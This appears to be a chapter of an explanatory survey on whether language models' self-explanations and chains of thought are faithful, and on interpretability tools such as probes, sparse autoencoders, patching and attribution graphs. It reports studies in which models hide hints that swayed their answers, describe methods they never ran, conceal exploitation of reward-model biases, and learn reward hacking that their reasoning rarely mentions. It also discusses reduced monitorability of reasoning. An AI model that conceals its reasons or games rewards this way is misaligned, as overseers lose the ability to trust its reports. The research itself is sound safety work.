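The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model gives a fluent reply within seconds, and the user doesn't need extra runs on altered prompts or access to the weights. What the model writes can take three forms, which deserve different levels of confidence.

If the warfarin user reads "No" and asks why, the model writes a rationale, such as "Taking both raises the risk of bleeding." Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer: "The label reads warfarin. Warfarin slows clotting. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed. So the answer is no." A user can also ask the model to imitate the methods in the previous section by listing important words with scores or writing a counterfactual edit, such as "If you had asked about paracetamol, I would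 have said yes."

A rationale cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer was complete before the rationale began. A chain of thought can. Write c for the chain and a for the answer. The probability of the answer is then a sum over all the chains the model might write:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,c)$$

If p(a | x, c) depends on c, the reasoning text causally affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty per cent of them own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model writes out 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and then picks the option "7.2%". A Transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so writing down an intermediate result gives it more steps of computation, because later tokens can draw on that result. But if p(a |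 x, c) is much the same for every chain, the model reached its answer from the question alone, and the reasoning had little effect on the answer even though it came first.

### What training rewards

Training on text adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the training text, the same sum over tokens that attribution methods use as a score. Each term in the sum concerns only which token comes next, so none compares an explanation with the computation that produced the answer. A rationale about drug interactions scores well if it resembles what pharmacists write, regardless of what led the model to answer "No". Developers usually add a later stage of training that rewards responses people prefer. The judges see only the text, so this stage favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

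A self-written explanation can still be accurate, because attention gives the model access, as it writes, to results it computed when it read the question. But training doesn't specifically favor accurate explanations, so researchers have to test them, either by studying the model's behavior or by comparing the explanations with its internal activity, which the next section covers.

### Checking the model's claims about itself

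The easiest kind of self-explanation to test is a counterfactual, such as a model's claim that its answer would not have been "No" if the question had said "paracetamol" instead of "ibuprofen". The user can make that change and ask again. If the answer is still "No", the claim was wrong.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, ran this test on a large scale. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, for example whether a "Nikon D850" in one shop's catalogue is the same camera as a "Nikon D750" in another's. The study used ten datasets and three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict, a score for every field or word, and an edited pair of records meant to reverse the verdict.

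The scores depended on the wording of the request. Teofili and colleagues tried a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples, then compared the resulting rankings of fields using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, and the other two models were often between 0 and 0.5. The rankings of whole fields also bore little relation to the rankings of the words inside them. For example, a model might score the product name as the most important field but give its high word scores to words in other fields.

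Teofili and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring features, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and recording how fast the model's F1 score fell. The measure is the area under the curve of F1 against the share of features removed, so a low value means that the feature scores picked out features the model needed. They compared the self-explanations with post-hoc methods, which alter the records and run the model again.

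| Test | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the removal curve, fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Area under the removal curve, words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Edits to fields that reversed the verdict | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The comparison somewhat favours the post-hoc methods. One of them, CERTA, creates counterfactuals by copying values from a third record until the verdict changes. Its edits worked 100% of the time, but CERTA had already run the test that the study used to grade them. CERTA's rankings of fields and words also agreed only weakly with each other, with average correlations between 0.15 and 0.35. Still, a model's statement that an edit would change its verdict is a plain prediction about its own behaviour, and 19 to 37% of these predictions about fields were wrong.

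Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had worked out their scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5's replies most often described LIME, including the formula for weighting altered copies of the input. LIME needs the model's output on many such copies, but nobody had run the model on any. Several of ChatGPT-5's replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama's replies named a different method from one record to the next. Claude's replies consistently described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that disagree, and stated that it had not carried out the full LIME procedure. Claude's account is the most believable of the three, but it is also a self-explanation, and its consistency doesn't show that it is true.

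Self-explanations can still help narrow the search for important features. Ellmer, a hybrid method from the same study, collects self-explanations from all three prompts and keeps the features they name most often, starting with half of the fields or five words. If those features carry too little of the total score, it adds more. A post-hoc method then tests only the listed features by running the model. With CERTA as the post-hoc method, Ellmer's faithfulness scores differed from CERTA's own by 0.01 on average. Across all conditions, the full post-hoc methods kept a small advantage. The paper reports token savings of up to a factor of ten in its abstract and a factor of ten to a hundred in its results.

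### Planting a hint

Free-text reasoning does not make a prediction as definite as "a particular edit would change the answer", so to test it, researchers have to create a situation in which they know part of the true cause of the model's answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding biasing features to the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the right answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features swayed the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

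The usual version of the test has four steps. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. She keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and counts how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

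Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. It added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU (general academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of reasoning were longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain is not a sign of faithfulness.

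Young repeated the experiment on twelve models with published weights, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026, using 498 questions and versions of the same six hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56% and 81%.

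DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and its rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in Young's. This difference is not good evidence that models have become much more likely to disclose hints since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, which makes them easier to mention. He also points out that the hosted model may have changed and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

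The judge matters a great deal. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as his main judge and asked it whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also ran a second procedure, which counted any chain containing certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two procedures gave these rates:

| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
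| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects B" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every chain with the professor hint met the looser standard, but Claude classified only about half as relying on the hint. A chain might begin "The professor says B, but let me work it out", and then work its way to B. Whether that counts as an admission is a matter of judgement, and Young had no human labels to settle it. By Claude's count, hints that involved breaking rules were acknowledged far more often than social pressure, but the looser procedure gave the professor hint the highest rate of all. If Claude's count is the better one, that is a problem for everyday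 use, because users mention what they already believe far more often than prompts contain a stolen answer key.

Most users read the final answer and skip the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. The prompt could also explain it, because it told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of one letter and a line of justification has little room for anything else.

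### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any short account in words must leave things out. Reasoning that does not mention the professor may still describe the rest of the process correctly.

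Their own hint experiments, on three small models, gave results as bleak as any. At least 80% of the switches came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then generated 128 chains for each question. For a question where n of these samples switched to the hinted answer and c of the n mentioned the hint, they estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention it:

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

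With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples hardly helped when hints were in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steep rise indicates incompleteness, because more samples would not help if the reasoning were truly unfaithful.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If each chain had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The user reads only one chain, so it doesn't help her if another sample would have mentioned the professor.

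Their more persuasive evidence is causal. They report that a hint can act partly through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. The professor's opinion might, for instance, lead the model to focus on facts that favour B, and those facts then lead it to choose B. Such reasoning helps produce the answer but hides the hint's influence on the argument. Whether to call it faithful depends on what the reader needs. A developer checking the model's grasp of pharmacology may find it informative, but it would not show an auditor the undue influence she was looking for.

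### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can test whether the reasoning text affects the answer by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues developed four ways to do this in 2023, and later studies still use them. Their main model had 175 billion parameters. They sampled 100 reasoning chains, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice tasks.

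- **Early answering.** Cut the chain off after each sentence and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is already the final one, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
- **Adding a mistake.** Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In the television example, changing 24% to 20% led the model to 6%, which was not among the options, and it then picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%.
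- **Filler.** Replace the chain with rows of dots. If accuracy stayed high, the benefit would come from the extra computation, whatever the words said.
- **Paraphrasing.** Reword the beginning of the chain and let the model carry on. If performance dropped, the exact wording might carry information that a human reader can't see.

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden computation or a private code in this model.

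A model's answers can depend on its chain of reasoning even when the chain barely improves accuracy. On the logic test LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended more heavily on the chain than in any other task except AQuA. Checking whether reasoning improves accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for these tests.

Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. If the answer stays the same when the chain is cut short, the rest of the text was unnecessary, but the text could still correctly describe what the network had worked out. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is added, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the chain and corrected the error. If the answer changes, the text had some influence, but it may leave out other influences, as with the professor.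 The tests also share a problem with attribution methods that delete words, because a row of dots or a chain that stops halfway is unlike most of the model's training data.

### Removing knowledge from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the text. Their method splits the chain of thought into steps and trains the model to make one step unlikely, while a penalty keeps the rest of its behaviour close to the original. The researcher then asks the question again without any chain of thought. If the answer changes, it depended on what that step expressed. In the warfarin case, she might train the model to make "ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed" unlikely and check whether it still answers "No".

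In its basic form the test counts a chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer:

$$f=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M(x)\neq M^{(i)}(x)\text{ for some step } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where M(x) is the original model's answer and M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model after unlearning step i. One important step out of ten is enough to pass, and the other nine could be padding.

This is called parametric faithfulness because it concerns the model's parameters, while tests that alter the prompt or the chain measure contextual faithfulness. A chain can fail one kind of test and pass the other. Suppose the model would answer "No" with or without its reasoning, because it learned about warfarin and bleeding in training. Replacing the chain with dots doesn't change the answer, so the chain fails the contextual test. Unlearning the fact about bleeding may well change the answer, in which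 case the chain passes the parametric test.

Zaman and Srivastava found many disagreements of this kind when they applied two other tests to chains that had failed the hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the unlearning test could assess passed it, on every task and with every hint. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma-3-4B, unlike Llama-3.2-3B, did relatively better on the test with dots than on the unlearning test.

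Unlearning is limited to models whose weights are available and to problems where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. This excludes problems where the reasoning changed the answer. Unlearning can test only knowledge stated in the chain, so it can't detect the influence of a hint that the chain doesn't mention. It also works less well for arithmetic than for facts, because suppressing a number or a plus sign damages the model's other calculations too. A changed answer then reveals little about whether the model relied on the step being tested.

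### Training a model to pass the tests

If all these tests measured one underlying property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a procedure called FaithMATE. It samples several chains for each question, scores them with one test, and trains the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. The researchers then run all the tests again. They used three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA. The tests were Lanham's four, the unlearning test, and a comparison of the input words that mattered for the reasoning with those that mattered for the answer.

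Training on one of Lanham's contextual tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the unlearning score improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues call the relationship positive but asymmetric and recommend the unlearning score as the more reliable target. The asymmetry is slight in these counts and lies more in how unevenly the contextual tests perform as targets. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on that score directly, while training on added mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

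Lanham's four tests did not agree especially well with one another either. Training on one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training a model to react to added mistakes worsened its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that a good paraphrasing score requires the answer to stay the same when the wording changes, while good scores on the other three tests require it to change when the chain of thought is damaged. A model that learns to react to every change will therefore do badly on paraphrasing.

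Combining models trained on different tests produced much larger gains. For Llama 3.1-8B, merging a model trained on early answering with one trained on filler raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38. Separately, the two models had reached 0.15 and 0.17. The merged model did worse than the original on paraphrasing.

It is less clear whether these gains bring the reasoning closer to the model's computation. One prompt in the study included a question about a good way to improve health and the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose "a spa trip" but wrote that a spa might not improve health at all. After training, it linked the spa to the fact about rest. The new reasoning reads better and agrees with the answer, but the same could be true of a justification that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the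 improvement shared across several contextual tests to closer agreement between reasoning and answer. They don't claim to have validated the tests.

Faithfulness training did not reduce average accuracy. Accuracy rose in every configuration on OpenBookQA, by 6 to 8% on average, and hardly changed on LogiQA.

### Tasks that need the reasoning

Written reasoning is still worth inspecting when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it, because the intermediate results have to appear somewhere in the text. Lanham and colleagues offer this as a likely reason why AQuA stood out. The model got 28% of those problems right without reasoning, close to guessing among five options, and 43% with it. On the easiest science questions, it scored 96% with or without reasoning. They also found that reasoning was less faithful on easier versions of the same addition problems.

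On this view, the reasoning behind the warfarin answer deserves little weight, because a capable model can recall that interaction in one step. The reasoning behind a dosing schedule for a patient who takes ten medicines would deserve more, because the model would probably need to work through it in writing. But as models improve, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones on most of the tasks Lanham and colleagues studied, presumably because they could do more without it. Even when a model needs the text for a calculation, the text may not reveal everything else that shaped the answer.

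A model's written reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour without being completely faithful. Monitorability is how well a reader, or another model, can detect a particular behaviour from the reasoning. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be useful for this even when it isn't a full account of the computation. For example, a model that plans a fraud over many steps may have to write down parts of the plan, even if it leaves other things out.

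Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to how it reached its answer. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences might also push a model to disguise reasoning that would score badly, though their paraphrasing test found no sign of a hidden code. Rewarding results alone may be enough to make reasoning less faithful. In one of Anthropic's 2025 experiments, according to Young, reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, and its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers could train models to mention hints and get reasoning that passes the hint test without being any more faithful.

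OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models, as Gizmodo notes, though the company thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Monitorability depends on architecture as well as training. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until models reason in steps that people cannot read at all.

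## Explanations drawn from the model's internal computation

A model's account of its own reasoning is more text from the same network, so researchers who have the weights often examine the network instead. At each token position, a Transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each of its layers (commonly several dozen) reads and adds to. Within a layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information that attention has brought in. The model computes the next-token scores from the residual stream after the last layer. The numbers that the network produces on a particular prompt are called activations, and they change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay fixed.

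Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's activations lead to its outputs. Its methods also apply to rerankers, which reorder search results, and to models that take images as input.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for the warfarin system, a researcher could collect prompts that mention a blood thinner and prompts that don't, record the activation h at one layer for each, and fit

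$$p(\text{blood thinner}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On a new prompt, the probe gives the probability that the concept is present. It takes almost no computation, so a developer can run it on every request.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information can be read from the model's internal state, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something other than the intended concept. If every training prompt about blood thinners came from a patient leaflet, the probe could be detecting the style of leaflets. A large enough probe can even memorise its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by giving words random labels and testing how well the same kind of probe learns them. Probes are also limited to finding concepts that somebody thought to label.

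### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a model's concepts without labeled examples. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one at a time is a poor way to find concepts. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is then a direction that involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

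An SAE describes an activation x as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild x:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f+b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in many features. Developers usually keep each decoder direction at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

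Two numbers can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart. If the activation points along the first direction with length 2, its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. If the first two concepts are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be. So the arrangement works well when few concepts are active together.

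The output is a short list of active features for each token. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Like information found by a probe, an active feature does not necessarily influence the answer.

The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "during". They used transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, and found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts. Larger dictionaries of features made the problem worse. Narrow features can also leave gaps in general ones, so that a feature for American cities, for example, omits New York and Los Angeles.

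### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail, and three runs of the model:

- **Clean run.** The prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin". The researcher saves the activations.
- **Corrupted run.** "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", and the model answers "Sacramento".
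- **Patched run.** The researcher runs the Oakland prompt again but overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run.

Let m be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If m is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, R is 0.75. Repeating the test for each layer and position shows where the difference between Dallas and Oakland matters.

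The map shows where activations affect the answer but not what they represent, since a patch carries over everything the model has computed about Dallas at that point. It also leaves out computation that both prompts share, such as recognising a question about capitals. Duplicates cause the same problem as in leave-one-out. If two attention heads carry the same information, restoring either one may bring back "Austin", while disabling only one in the clean run may change very little. Patching may also put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce.

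### Tracing the capital of Texas

Patching is slow when nobody knows which of thousands of components to test. An attribution graph suggests a whole chain of steps between the prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from transcoders. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. In the cross-layer version, features at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

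$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. Training again balances reconstruction error against the number of active features.

For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add "error nodes" to make up the difference between its output and the real one. They also fix the attention weights at the values the model used. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

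$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a_s is the activity of s and w the connection between them. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the weak ones, and people group the remaining features by meaning.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contains the two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, "capital" activates a group labelled "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin".

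The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's account on the original model. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that aren't American states also worked but required a stronger intervention.

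The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that bypasses the Texas step. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributed on the original prompt. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model fetched information from "Dallas".

In other prompts, that omission hides all the computation of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model chose B because of a feature that marks tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because attention performed that step. The hint experiments on chain of thought also use multiple-choice questions, so these graphs would be a poor way to check them.

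The graph also omits inactive features, which can matter to an explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did.

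### Comparing the model's story with its internals

Lindsey and colleagues also compared a graph with the model's own explanation. They asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. In the graph, one path estimates the total at roughly 92, another adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a last digit of 5, and the two results combine to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described the school method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens".

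The method Haiku described is a good way to add, but it does not match what the model did. The graph contains something like the first step, since the model looks up 6 + 9, but it has no carrying and no column of tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to add and to explain addition separately.

Interventions support the two paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to 8, as 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so even this simple sum isn't fully explained.

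Internal analysis can also reveal something a model avoids saying. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to avoid disclosing this. A feature for these biases was active on all 100 short questions in a set when they were in chat format, but on only one without that format. One bias favoured adding a verse about the poem just written, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew roughly what the model was concealing, whereas an auditor of a commercial model would not.

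### Can a model notice an injected thought?

Other experiments test whether a model can report its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a chosen concept, such as "oceans", while the model was running, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To pass, the model had to say yes and name the concept.

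*Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of the method on open models, notes that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other tests in the original study asked models to tell injected thoughts from text in the prompt, to detect outputs they hadn't intended, and to control their internal states on request. VentureBeat reports that models often missed weak injections and fixated on the concept when the injection was strong. Some versions claimed to detect thoughts when there were none. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the test was on "hard mode", partly because the models had never seen such a task in training.

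Models seem better at noticing a disturbance than at identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models, which could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be, so the paper attributes most of the ability to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

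Training can improve the reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to detect injected concepts, and the model correctly named some that were not in its training, such as "volcano".

Even perfect scores on this task would be weak evidence that a model's rationale can be trusted, because the model only has to name one concept that a researcher has made unusually strong. To explain its "no" about warfarin, the model would have to report which of many ordinary activations caused the answer, and how.

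### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest why models can report some of their internal states and not others. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate how a small change in the activation h at position t would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones, and average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

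$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

W_U is the matrix that turns the final activations into token scores, so the result is a ranked list of words. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

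Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can express the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To find out whether it matters more than its size suggests, they built representations of concepts by other means, split each into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped the two parts separately in Sonnet 4.5:

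| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five words when the model reports its choice | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of a concept's representation has little effect on these tasks unless it works through the J-space. Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the question. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about the language of the passage. It also changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the question asked for an author in that language. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This clearly shows the trouble with probes, because the same readable information affected some outputs but not others.

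A model can therefore use information that isn't in the part of its activations it uses to make reports. The evidence is mixed on whether this explains the addition case. For a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. In another test, though, swaps between small numbers worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens misses them.

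The lens can also detect objections that don't appear in the model's reply. When researchers wrote the opening of Sonnet 4.5's reply to commit it to an option it had rejected, "BUT" rose in the lens. The model still argued for the option in 88% of cases.

The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. People can also read a list of words as a complete thought by filling in the connections themselves. For example, when the model was told not to think about something, "damn" often appeared along with the forbidden concept. Gurnee and colleagues read this as the model registering its failure, but they call that interpretation speculative and haven't shown that the failure caused the word to appear.

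The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed drafts with Anthropic, and some of the final experiments respond to their questions. The comparison concerns the role information plays, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Nearly all the numbers come from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders don't have. However, *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

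### How far to believe the features

Features only approximate the activations they describe. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku left an error of 21.7%, even with an average of 235 features active per token. They also replaced every MLP in a smaller research model with a transcoder. On prompts that the original model got right without high confidence, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token half the time. Error nodes make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's, but they don't explain it. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

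The intervention tests are also less strict than they look. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and choose the layers where the effect is largest. Their technique holds activations in the altered layers fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects there. The graphs' estimates of how strongly features affect one another had a respectable rank correlation of 0.72 with measured effects, but errors in predicting the effect of a change grow quickly over later layers. As Lindsey and colleagues say, changes in the model's output are the best evidence.

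The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random starting point of its training. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained large SAEs on Llama 3 8B with the same data but different starting points, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that appears in one run may still point to something real, but no single run gives a complete list of the model's concepts.

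SAEs have also compared poorly with simpler tools on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes built on SAE features, particularly when the prompts differed from the training data. The same year, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features on more than a hundred classification datasets and found no consistent gain over standard methods.

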